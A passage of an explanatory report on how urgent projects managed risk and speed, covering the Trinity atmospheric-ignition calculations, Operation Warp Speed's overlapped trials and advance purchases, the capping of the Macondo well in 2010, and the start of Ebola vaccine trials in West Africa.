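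Germany, the rival many of the scientists had feared, had surrendered in May. American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At the Berkeley meetings in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the surrounding air and spread around the world. The scientists had to answer Teller's question before they could test a bomb.

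Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled what happened next. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He said he soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. At Los Alamos, Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who studied it in more detail.

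The fullest surviving calculation is a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946. It came a year after Trinity, so it may not match exactly what the scientists relied on at the time. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that a fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding air. The three physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of production to get a safety factor, and the reaction dies out if that factor is above 1.

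They deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that nuclei energetic enough to touch would always react, and that all the energy from fusion would stay in the air nearby. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 at more than a hundred billion degrees.

The margin of 1.6 assumed air far hotter than any bomb could have made it. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air around an explosion at a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower, where nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse. By the 1946 figures, heating a large enough volume of air to the dangerous temperature would have taken the energy from completely splitting more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb split about a kilogram. The report's abstract, which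 Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, adds that in a very large fireball the electrons would lose still more energy to light. Bethe (2020), in an older article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted, argued that nuclear reactions would be rarer around an exploding bomb than in an ordinary star, because the center of the star is much hotter.

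The scientists disagreed about how much doubt was left. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain at Trinity and worried only that the initiator might fail. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had concluded in 1942 that they needed more experiments. But nobody measured nitrogen fusion until the early 1950s, when it proved less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. That report allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

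In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than three in a million. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million.) Buck's figure is widely repeated but should carry no weight. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* adds that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could produce such a number, and that the 1946 report contains nothing from which to derive one.

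Ord is glad that the team took Teller's question seriously, but he criticizes how they settled it. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the people who checked the danger also wanted the bomb. He points to Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. Los Alamos scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but they had missed an important reaction, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted. A numerical error would have had to be enormous to make Trinity dangerous, so an overlooked reaction was the more serious worry.

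The scientists could not test at full scale whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because the test would have caused the disaster if they were wrong. They could recover from a failed implosion, which would have used up one bomb's worth of plutonium and set them back some weeks. The change of course at Los Alamos depended on tests that could fail without disaster, and on problems for which the project could fund a second solution before anyone knew whether the first would fail.

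## Overlapping stages and buying before the results in Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led it with General Gustave Perna. The US government backed six vaccines in case some failed, just as Los Alamos could rely on a uranium bomb while it tried to make a plutonium one work. The government also paid for hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked.

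A new vaccine usually took about ten years, according to *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?* (2024), an economic evaluation of the program by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues. The United States authorized its first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

### Work done before the pandemic

Coronaviruses use spike proteins to enter human cells, and a vaccine can train the immune system to recognize the spike. Researchers had already studied it in the earlier coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and many of the most useful antibodies attach to the shape it has before entry. Scientists working on MERS found they could lock the spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids. Several companies made the same change to the spike in their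 COVID-19 vaccines.

Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, were developing vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Tiny fat particles carry the mRNA into cells, which then make the spike. To switch to another disease, a company changes the instructions and keeps the rest of the method. No regulator had yet licensed an mRNA vaccine, but governments had funded the technology for years. In 2016 a US health agency awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop one against Zika, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a report by CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines. CEPI itself had allocated more than $140 million to MERS vaccines (CEPI, 2021).

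Moderna and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, settled the sequence of their vaccine on 13 January, as *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* recounts. The design took only two days, so faster thinking could have saved two days at most. Making and testing the vaccine took the other eleven months.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since genome |
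|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists publish the genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna's design is ready | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 23 April | First volunteer receives Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine | 103 |
| 15 May | US government announces Warp Speed | 125 |
| 27 July | Both vaccines enter phase 3 | 198 |
| 2 December | Britain authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 326 |
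| 11 December | The US authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
| 18 December | The US authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

### Which stages overlapped

In an ordinary vaccine program, most stages begin only after the previous one ends. Researchers first test the vaccine in animals. Phase 1 checks its safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, and phase 2 looks for side effects and signs of protection in up to a few hundred. Phase 3 compares illness among thousands of people who receive either the vaccine or a placebo. The company then applies for a license, and it usually doesn't build most of its factory capacity until it knows the outcome.

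Companies work this way partly to save money. Two of them told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that the later stages cost the most and that each result helps them decide whether to pay for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) and CEPI's study together show how the 2020 schedule differed:

| Stage | Ordinary program | Covid-19 vaccines | Change |
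|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least half of the six companies started phase 1 with some unfinished | Overlapped |
| First batch for human trials | Several months | One week at BioNTech | Shortened |
| Phases 1 and 2 | Rarely much less than a year each | Phase 3 began after 13 weeks at Pfizer and 19 at Moderna | Shortened and overlapped |
| Data review before phase 3 | Six months at one company | Three weeks | Shortened |
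| Phase 3 | 26 to 48 months | About four months | Shortened |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials | Overlapped |
| Filing and regulator's review | About 12 months | Less than a month | Shortened |

Phase 3 saved the most time. A Phase 3 trial can end once enough participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccinated group with the control group, and at the same level of risk, 30,000 people produce cases ten times as fast as 3,000. Pfizer enrolled 30,000 in 54 days. The trials would have taken longer if the disease had been less widespread, and AstraZeneca added sites in Brazil and South Africa because it expected more infections there.

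Companies also cut the idle time between steps, such as handovers and committee reviews. CEPI estimates that this idle time normally totals about twelve months but came to less than three weeks in 2020. Preparing trial data for analysis typically takes three to six weeks, but Pfizer had its data ready 22 hours after the last entries.

Operation Warp Speed did not shorten every interval. Volunteers still had to wait three or four weeks between doses of the two mRNA vaccines, and their immune systems needed time to respond. Regulators also wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. That is less than the six months usual for a full license, but GAO notes that most side effects appear within about six weeks. All six companies collected early safety results from a small group before starting a large trial.

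### Choosing the portfolio

Slaoui and Hepburn (2020), in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, explained the program's choices in the New England Journal of Medicine. They planned to support eight vaccines, two from each of four types:

- mRNA vaccines;
- viral vectors, which use a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike into cells;
- protein vaccines, which contain the spike itself and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response;
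- live vectors, which use a weakened virus that can still multiply in the body.

To qualify for Operation Warp Speed, a vaccine candidate needed good data from animals or early human trials. It also had to be able to enter phase 3 between July and November 2020 and produce a result by the middle of 2021. Its maker had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by then.

The government eventually announced six vaccines, all from the first three types. D'Souza and colleagues put the ordinary chance that a vaccine succeeds at 7 percent. If six vaccines each had that chance and failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be only 35 percent (1 − 0.93⁶). The planners had reason to expect better, because they knew the target and had chosen candidates with early data. But all six vaccines targeted the spike, so they shared a possible point of failure, just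 as both kinds of atomic bomb had depended on uranium ore.

### Building a plant before the trial ends

At-risk production means paying for plants or products before knowing whether the design works. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and would be useless if its vaccine failed. The vaccine's trial has four months left, and construction will take at least that long. Starting construction now instead of waiting for the result risks the $1 billion to get doses four months sooner.

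To value those months, D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that getting the program's capacity three months earlier would be worth $360 billion to the United States, or $120 billion a month. If a plant supplied a twentieth of the capacity, each month gained would be worth about $6 billion, and four months $24 billion.

Let *p* be the chance that the vaccine works. If it works, the country gains $24 billion, and it would have paid for the plant anyway. If it fails, the country loses the $1 billion. The expected gain, in billions of dollars, is 24*p* − (1 − *p*). At a 20 percent chance of success, that is 4.8 − 0.8, or $4 billion. The expected gain is positive whenever the chance of success is above 4 percent.

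A company would have less reason to invest before the results. The same evaluation puts the social value of a vaccine at $6,000 and its price at $60, so the seller receives about 1 percent of the benefit. Even if all revenue were profit, selling four months earlier would bring the company $0.24 billion, so it would need a chance of success above 81 percent to justify the early investment.

| Chance the vaccine works | Expected gain to the country | Expected gain to the company |
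|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.25 billion | −$0.94 billion |
| 20% | $4.0 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| 50% | $11.5 billion | −$0.38 billion |
| 90% | $21.5 billion | $0.12 billion |

The plant's cost and share of capacity are invented. The calculation also overstates the value of a second or third successful vaccine, since people who already have a good one gain less from another. But the gap between the two columns is wide enough to explain why companies would not have built this much capacity at their own expense.

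### The contracts and the two departments

The government paid in two ways. Push funding covers a company's costs whether or not its vaccine works. Pull funding pays only for a successful product, and here it meant advance purchase contracts, in which the government agreed to buy doses before a vaccine had authorization. Pull funding gives a company a strong reason to finish, but it is an expensive way to attract vaccines that are unlikely to work. A company that spends $1 billion on a vaccine with a 10 percent chance of success needs a $10 billion reward to break even on average. All six companies got purchase contracts, and all except Pfizer also got push funding.

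The health department's agencies supported research, helped design trials and reviewed the results. The defense department brought experience in contracting and logistics, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions. GAO found that the two departments had used emergency powers to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. They also arranged faster visas for foreign technicians and requested 16 military staff to check quality at two plants. Some suppliers still took 4 to 12 weeks to deliver items that had previously shipped within a week.

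By the end of 2020 the departments had committed about $13 billion. The usual figure for the whole program is $18 billion, though D'Souza and colleagues also cite an estimate of $30 billion. Purchase orders for vaccines eventually reached $29.2 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. Officials moved quickly by working outside the usual procedures, which left fewer checks against waste and fraud.

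### Results by candidate

Vaccine efficacy is the share of illness that a vaccine prevents in a trial. In Pfizer's trial, 8 people in the vaccine group fell ill with Covid-19, against 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Moderna's counts were 11 and 185, or 94 percent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, had said in advance that it wanted at least 50 percent. That threshold and the contract values below appear in ANCOR's *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022).

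| Vaccine | Type | Federal contracts by late 2020 | Efficacy in main or US trial | Outcome in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | 95% | Authorized December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | 94% | Authorized December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | 67%, one dose | Authorized February 2021, later restricted |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 74% | Never authorized |
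| Novavax | Protein | $1.67 billion | 90% | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | Phase 3 began in 2021 | Never authorized |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the trials took place at different times and Johnson & Johnson counted only moderate and severe illness. Later studies confirmed that the mRNA vaccines worked outside trials. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* cites a 2024 analysis of 50 studies, in which the vaccines prevented 84 to 86 percent of hospitalizations among adults. Protection declined over time and with new variants.

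Protein vaccines were the only type in the portfolio with an established record, and they finished last. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after the first version produced a weak response in older people. AstraZeneca's US trial stopped for about seven weeks while regulators investigated a participant's illness. In January 2021, Merck abandoned its two live-vector vaccines, which were outside the six, because the immune response was too weak.

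The contracts with AstraZeneca and Sanofi were worth up to $3.3 billion and supplied no vaccine for use in the United States. D'Souza and colleagues put the harm from the pandemic at $26 billion a day, so the two contracts cost about as much as three hours of the pandemic. At-risk production also failed at a Baltimore factory that made two of the vaccines, where workers contaminated one with material from the other and ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

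The program met its date for the first doses but fell far short on quantity. At the launch Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, about ten times too many, according to BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021). By December officials hoped to vaccinate 20 million people before the new year. As of 30 December the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 12.4 million doses delivered and 2.8 million given. Reports of vaccinations ran some days late, but most of the delivered doses clearly had not been given yet. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had promised to deliver by the end of March.

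### How much the program caused

Pfizer's vaccine is the main reason to doubt that the program deserves all the credit. Pfizer paid for its own trials and factories, and its contract paid $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only if it delivered an authorized vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose three weeks before the program began, and Britain authorized the vaccine nine days before the United States did. Vanity Fair's account of the program (2023) accepted that some companies would have succeeded without the government. However, the German government supported BioNTech, so public money did play a part.

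Other countries also moved quickly. Researchers at Oxford began a combined phase 2 and 3 trial of the AstraZeneca vaccine in May 2020, and Britain authorized it on 30 December. China and Russia approved vaccines in July and August, but without phase 3 evidence that the vaccines prevented illness, so their earlier approvals are not evidence that these countries could have finished the same work sooner.

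There is a stronger case for crediting the program with Moderna's success. Moderna had never brought a product to market, and it needed help to pay for a 30,000-person trial and a large manufacturing network. It started phase 3 on the same day as Pfizer, a far larger company. But the health department had already offered Moderna up to $483 million in April, a month before the program began, and would probably have kept supporting the company even without the program.

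Manufacturing experience may explain some of the differences between companies. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* concludes that developers did better if they had brought vaccines to market before or worked with a partner that had. Sanofi and GSK are an exception, since they were among the world's largest vaccine makers.

D'Souza and colleagues credit the program with saving 140,000 American lives and $2 trillion, figures they take from a study of what vaccination achieved in its first months. The program deserves all of that credit only if Americans would otherwise have had no vaccine in those months, which is unlikely given Pfizer's progress. A smaller effect would still have justified the money. At $120 billion a month, supplying the doses eight days earlier would have covered even the $30 billion estimate of the cost. The program probably did more to increase the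 number of doses available in early 2021 than to speed up the first authorization.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends this approach only where most of those involved agree on a specific, urgent goal and the fundamental research is already done. Both were true by May 2020. Overlapping the stages and buying early also depended on money being able to reduce the remaining uncertainty, by paying for more candidates, larger trials and spare factories, and on trials giving a clear answer within months.

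## Company and government engineers capping the Macondo well, 2010

A lack of proven equipment and data constrained BP, the oil company whose Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, more than money did. One contractor recalled that when BP's engineers needed a machine shop and "couldn't jump the line, they bought the machine shop." But BP had no equipment proven at the well's depth of 5,000 feet, and few reliable measurements to work from. It stopped the flow on 15 July, the 87th day, after earlier attempts had failed or caught only part of the oil.

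The explosion killed eleven workers, and the drilling rig, Deepwater Horizon, sank two days later. *Stopping the Spill*, a preliminary staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, is the most detailed account of the response. It draws partly on confidential interviews. Experts told the staff that the industry trusted only one method, a relief well, which meets the damaged well deep underground so that crews can seal it with mud and cement. BP expected this to take about 100 days. It started one relief well on 2 May and, because Interior Secretary Ken Salazar insisted on a backup, another on 17 May. Its other efforts aimed to stop or collect the oil sooner.

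*The 2010 Gulf of Mexico Oil Well Blowout* (Safina, 2011) reports that the number of wells in water more than a mile deep had grown from about two dozen to nearly 300 in a decade, while accident plans still assumed that oil would leak from a tanker.

### Who held the data and who held the authority

BP and its contractors had the ships, the underwater robots, the well's design and the well data. The government had the legal power to approve or refuse each operation. Officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, reviewed BP's procedures in Houston and again in Louisiana before a Coast Guard admiral gave final permission. These officials looked for safety hazards but did not judge whether an operation was likely to work.

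The regulator had at most five people in Houston. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the engineering meetings on his schedule. When senior officials asked two of the regulator's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

On 10 May President Obama told Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to form a team of scientists to work with BP. Chu's advisers included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Engineers from three national laboratories and Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey, were already in Houston. Many of these people first had to learn how deepwater wells worked. They had no formal place in the chain of command, and one regulator who spent more than two months in the same building never dealt with the laboratory engineers. BP supplied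 data when asked but volunteered little, so the scientists had to know what to ask for. They had no set procedure for requests until mid-June.

### Three attempts in four weeks

BP first tried to close the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves and clamps on top of the well. One clamp, the blind shear ram, could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Engineers also tried to close another ram, but nearly ten days passed before anyone noticed that their control panel was connected to the wrong one. Transocean, the rig's owner, had changed the plumbing without properly recording it. Meanwhile, oil and sand were wearing down the parts. BP stopped trying on 5 May. Gamma-ray images later suggested that the blind shear ram had closed at least partway, but oil was still getting past it.

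BP had also spent about ten days adapting a 98-ton steel dome from shallow-water use. It planned to set the dome over the larger of two leaks and pipe the oil to a ship. When crews moved the dome into position on 7 May, methane from the well mixed with cold seawater and formed hydrates, an icy slush that blocked the opening and made the dome float upward. BP had planned to pump in warm water once the dome was in place, but it had not expected hydrates to form during installation. Its engineers gave the dome at best a 50 percent chance of success, though BP told the Interior Department the chance was "Medium/High". Outside experts said many people in the industry had expected hydrates to make it fail.

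On 16 May BP got a four-inch tube into the broken end of the riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. The tube reached far enough inside to draw in oil and gas without seawater, which kept hydrates from forming. It collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days, though oil kept escaping around it. On 25 May a meter recorded the tube collecting oil at a rate of 8,000 barrels a day, when the official estimate for the whole well was still 5,000.

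### The flow estimate and the top kill

Officials first estimated the flow at 1,000 barrels a day. Each revision was higher than the last, according to PBS's *New Gulf Oil Spill Flow Rate Estimate Released* (2010).

| Announced in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1,000 | BP is trying to close the blowout preventer |
| 28 April | 5,000 | The same attempts continue |
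| 27 May | 12,000–19,000 | The top kill is in its second day |
| 2 August | 53,000–62,000 | The well has been shut for 18 days |

The flow was hard to measure because the well had several leaks, including one where the bent riser had torn into many small holes, according to *Calculating Flow Rate* by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI). But The Maritime Executive's *Measuring the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* reports that responders said they did not need an accurate figure for their operations. The government did not form a technical group to produce one until 19 May. That day, WHOI's Richard Camilli told Congress that he could use sound to measure the flow to within a factor of two, which would have been enough to distinguish 5,000 barrels a day from 50,000. *Acoustic measurement of the Deepwater Horizon Macondo well flow rate* (Camilli, Di Iorio and colleagues, 2013) describes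 how his team made the measurement on 31 May. BP had abandoned its next attempt to stop the flow, the top kill, three days earlier.

In a top kill, crews pump heavy drilling mud into the top of a well fast enough to force the oil back down. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that the planned pumping was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels of oil a day were coming out. The national laboratories had modeled the operation using the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was 13,000. The official replied that a new estimate was coming, with a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000, but the operation went ahead. One contractor said the flow rate made no difference, but the National Commission's staff found nobody else who agreed.

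BP pumped mud at up to 53 barrels a minute on 26 May. The next day it pumped more slowly and added golf balls and scraps of tire rubber, hoping to clog the gaps in the blowout preventer. On 28 May it reached 80 barrels a minute, or 115,000 a day. That was about twice the probable flow of oil, but the mud entered near the top of the well, where the rising oil could carry it out through the riser. BP's chief executive had publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70 percent.

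BP's engineers met through the night and concluded instead that the blowout had probably broken the rupture disks in part of the well's steel lining, letting the mud escape sideways into the rock. These disks were weak points designed to burst and relieve pressure before it crushed the pipe. If they had broken, closing the well at the top would force oil out by the same route, and it might break through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it.

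BP had said its next step might be to close the well with a second blowout preventer, but it and the government now dropped that plan and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later concluded that the top kill had more likely failed because the flow was too strong. The low estimate may therefore have led BP to misdiagnose the failure and postpone the method that eventually worked. It's unclear how long the delay lasted. The staff paper dates serious planning for a cap to mid-June, but Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well*, recall that a cap became a leading option as soon as the top kill failed.

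The total is still less certain than the official figures suggest. The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* gives 4.9 million barrels, plus or minus about 10 percent, but BP argued that this was 20 to 50 percent too high. In 2015 a federal judge put the amount spilled at 3.19 million barrels, excluding oil BP had collected. Even half the government's total, though, would average more than 28,000 barrels a day, nearly twice the limit Tooms recalled for the top kill.

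### Collecting the oil and preparing to close the well

On 3 June BP fitted a loose cap over the cut end of the riser. This time it injected methanol to prevent hydrates, and within days a ship was collecting nearly 15,000 barrels a day. In mid-June a second vessel began burning up to 10,000 more barrels a day, which it drew through a side line on the blowout preventer, as Garwin had suggested on 12 May. BP's Doug Suttles had expected the first ship to collect most of the oil, and was surprised that the two vessels together could not keep up with the flow.

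The government supervised BP more closely after the top kill. On the night of 28 May, a regulator and a Coast Guard admiral entered a closed BP meeting and said they had a right to be there. From 19 June, BP had to submit each containment decision for review before acting on it.

The capping stack, which finally stopped the oil, was a smaller blowout preventer that fitted tightly on top of the failed one. The government pushed BP to add two pressure gauges accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi), because the failed preventer's only gauge was accurate to within 400 psi. BP rehearsed the installation on land, and its robots practiced removing bolts from a discarded piece of riser on the seabed. BP installed the stack between 10 and 12 July without incident.

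Before BP could close it, scientists had to work out what would happen if the rupture disks had broken. A Well Integrity Team from the Geological Survey, the national laboratories and several universities calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the sea floor. The government set a limit of 20,000. An intact well should build up more pressure than a leaking one, so BP and the government agreed in advance how to respond to the reading:

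| Pressure after closure | Likely meaning | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | A serious leak | Reopen within 6 hours |
| 6,000–7,500 psi | A smaller leak, or a reservoir that had lost much of its pressure | Keep shut for up to 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | Little risk of a leak | Keep shut for 48 hours |

Two hours before the test was due to start on 13 July, Exxon and Shell pointed out risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, postponed the test for a day while other experts reviewed them. Repairing a small leak in the stack took another day.

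### A reading of 6,600 psi

BP closed the stack on 15 July, and the pressure rose to about 6,600 psi. One scientist's original model implied a leak of 3,500 barrels a day, which would take nearly six days to reach the 20,000-barrel limit. If the model was right, keeping the well shut for one more night was unlikely to cause a disaster. But nobody could be sure how large any leak was, or whether the monitoring would detect it.

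After an hour and a half, Chu's advisers agreed that the well was leaking and that BP should reopen it. Apparently nobody at their meeting argued for keeping it shut. BP objected, and Coast Guard Admiral Kevin Cook reminded the officials that they had already agreed to allow 24 hours for a reading in this range. Cook persuaded them, and the well stayed shut overnight.

Paul Hsieh, a Geological Survey hydrologist in California, spent that night testing whether a well with no leak could produce the same reading. A colleague in Houston had sent him a phone photograph of the pressure curve. BP had already given the team its figures for the reservoir's volume and permeability and for the properties of the oil. Hsieh used MODFLOW, a program designed to simulate groundwater, and proceeded in four steps:

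1. He represented the reservoir as a square block of sand with sealed sides and the well at its center.
2. He simulated 55,000 barrels a day flowing out for 86 days.
3. He reduced the flow to zero in six equal steps, to approximate the closing of the valve.
4. He compared the calculated pressure with the gauge readings.

The calculated and measured pressures matched closely. By this calculation, the well had lost about 4.7 million barrels, or 4 percent of the oil in the reservoir. That loss had lowered the pressure on the remaining oil, which explained why the reading had fallen short of 7,500 psi. If the engineers had used a flow estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, they would have calculated a loss of only 0.4 percent and a higher pressure, and the actual reading would have looked more like a sign of a leak.

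BP presented a similar explanation the next morning, and participants disagree about whether its presentation or Hsieh's was more persuasive. The officials decided to keep the well shut and review the decision every six hours. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that the match did not rule out a leak.

The next day the pressure rose more slowly than the model predicted. The Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* recounts how Peter Flemings, a geologist at the school, went through BP's seismic surveys and well records and concluded that the reservoir was long and narrow. Once the model used that shape, it fitted the readings again. A fit is weaker evidence when people have adjusted the model to get it, so the scientists also needed a separate check.

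Survey ships used sound waves to look for oil collecting in the rock around the well. Hickman and colleagues estimated that the surveys would reveal a pool of 6,000 to 14,000 barrels, depending on its shape and contents. None had appeared by the eleventh day, so any leak at the depth of most concern had to be smaller than about 1,300 barrels a day (14,000 ÷ 11). Sonar surveys also found no oil or gas breaking through the sea floor. BP pumped in mud and cement in early August, and in September it finished sealing the well through the first relief well.

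### Whether oversight slowed BP

Tooms complained that the government's scientists slowed the work and that BP's engineers already knew how to manage risk. Some government engineers in Houston also found Chu's advisers a distraction at times. At the advisers' direction, BP put a pressure gauge on the loose cap and kept a robot tethered to it to report the readings. Teams at three national laboratories then tried to interpret the readings, although the gauge was probably broken.

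A more serious criticism concerns the top kill. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021) argues that it failed because the mud was too light and BP pumped it too slowly. The post relies on *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011), a study by engineers at Louisiana State University. Bud's Offshore Energy also claims that Chu stopped the operation over the objections of BP's engineers, and that continuing would probably have ended the spill 48 days earlier. But BP executives and government advisers told the National Commission's staff that both sides had agreed to stop. As the post points out, the July test showed that the well could withstand high pressure, but nobody knew that in May.

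In reply, government officials said that BP had repeatedly failed to plan for the worst case. McNutt, Chu and colleagues (2012) write in *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon* that the scientific work gave the government confidence that it had thoroughly checked each step. They were assessing their own work, and the well proved to be intact, so there is no direct evidence that they prevented a disaster. On 15 July their caution could have restarted the spill. The better evidence in their favor is that the accurate gauges and the rules agreed before the test helped people interpret an ambiguous reading.

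The possible harm also justified some delay. In July, each extra day added at most about 53,000 barrels to the spill. Suppose a break through the sea floor would have released a tenth of the reservoir, or 11 million barrels. A one-day review would then have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a break by about half a percentage point.

### Ixtoc I and the equipment built afterwards

BP stopped the Macondo flow in less than a third of the time it took crews to stop Ixtoc I, and at about thirty times the depth. Ixtoc I, a Mexican well, blew out in June 1979 in about 160 feet of water. Crews put a steel cone over the leak and pumped in mud and metal balls, but the well flowed for more than nine months until they sealed it through relief wells.

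Even so, three decades after Ixtoc I the industry still had no deepwater cap ready to use. BP's engineers discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the Macondo blowout, then spent much of the summer preparing equipment and deciding whether the cap was safe to use. Four other large oil companies announced a shared containment system in July 2010, and an interim version was ready the following February. A ready-made cap could have saved BP weeks of work, but someone would still have had to determine whether the well was safe to close. That judgment depended on outside experts with access to BP's data and on officials who could delay BP's decisions.

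## Running a trial before the epidemic ends: Ebola, 2014–2015

A vaccine trial can give an answer only while people are still catching the disease, so researchers who wanted to test Ebola vaccines in West Africa could lose their chance if they were delayed. Engineers at the Macondo well didn't face that risk when testing a cap, because the oil kept flowing until they stopped it. Health workers were trying to end the Ebola epidemic as fast as they could, and by early 2015 they were succeeding. Researchers had planned three trials to measure how well a vaccine worked. Only the one in Guinea had enough cases to do it, according to *Development of Pandemic Vaccines*.

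The Ebola virus spreads through the body fluids of people who are sick with the disease or have died of it. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone reported more than 28,000 cases between 2013 and 2015. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014, and in early September it called for much faster testing of vaccines.

### Why a falling infection rate makes a trial bigger

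Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. In a vaccine trial, power depends mainly on how many participants fall ill. The planners of STRIVE, a trial in Sierra Leone, calculated they needed at least 67 cases to detect the effect of a vaccine that prevented half of all illness, as Widdowson, Schrag and colleagues explain in *Implementing an Ebola Vaccine Study*.

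Suppose *N* people take part, half of them get the vaccine, and a share *r* of the unvaccinated fall ill during the trial. The unvaccinated group will have *rN*/2 cases, and the vaccinated group will have half as many, or *rN*/4. The total is 3*rN*/4, and setting it equal to 67 gives *N* = 89/*r*.

| Share of unvaccinated people who fall ill | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6,000 |
| 0.75% | 12,000 |
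| 0.15% | 60,000 |
| 0.015% | 600,000 |

STRIVE's planners first aimed for 6,000 participants, based on infection rates from near the peak of the epidemic. If the rate fell to a tenth of that level, they would need ten times as many people. *Estimating the probability of demonstrating vaccine efficacy in the declining Ebola epidemic* warns against relying on such calculations when the rate is changing, because they assume a fixed rate.

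The more effective a vaccine is, the fewer cases a trial needs to detect its effect. If researchers accept a one-in-five chance of missing the effect, the standard formula gives about 65 cases for a vaccine that prevents half of all illness and 22 for one that prevents 70 percent.

### Liberia and Sierra Leone

Liberian and American researchers opened the first of the three trials, PREVAIL I, on 2 February 2015. *Conventional Wisdom versus Actual Outcomes* (Larson, Baseler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the researchers planned the trial in less than three months, instead of the usual one to three years. They intended to give 600 people one of two vaccines or a placebo, and then add up to 27,570 more people.

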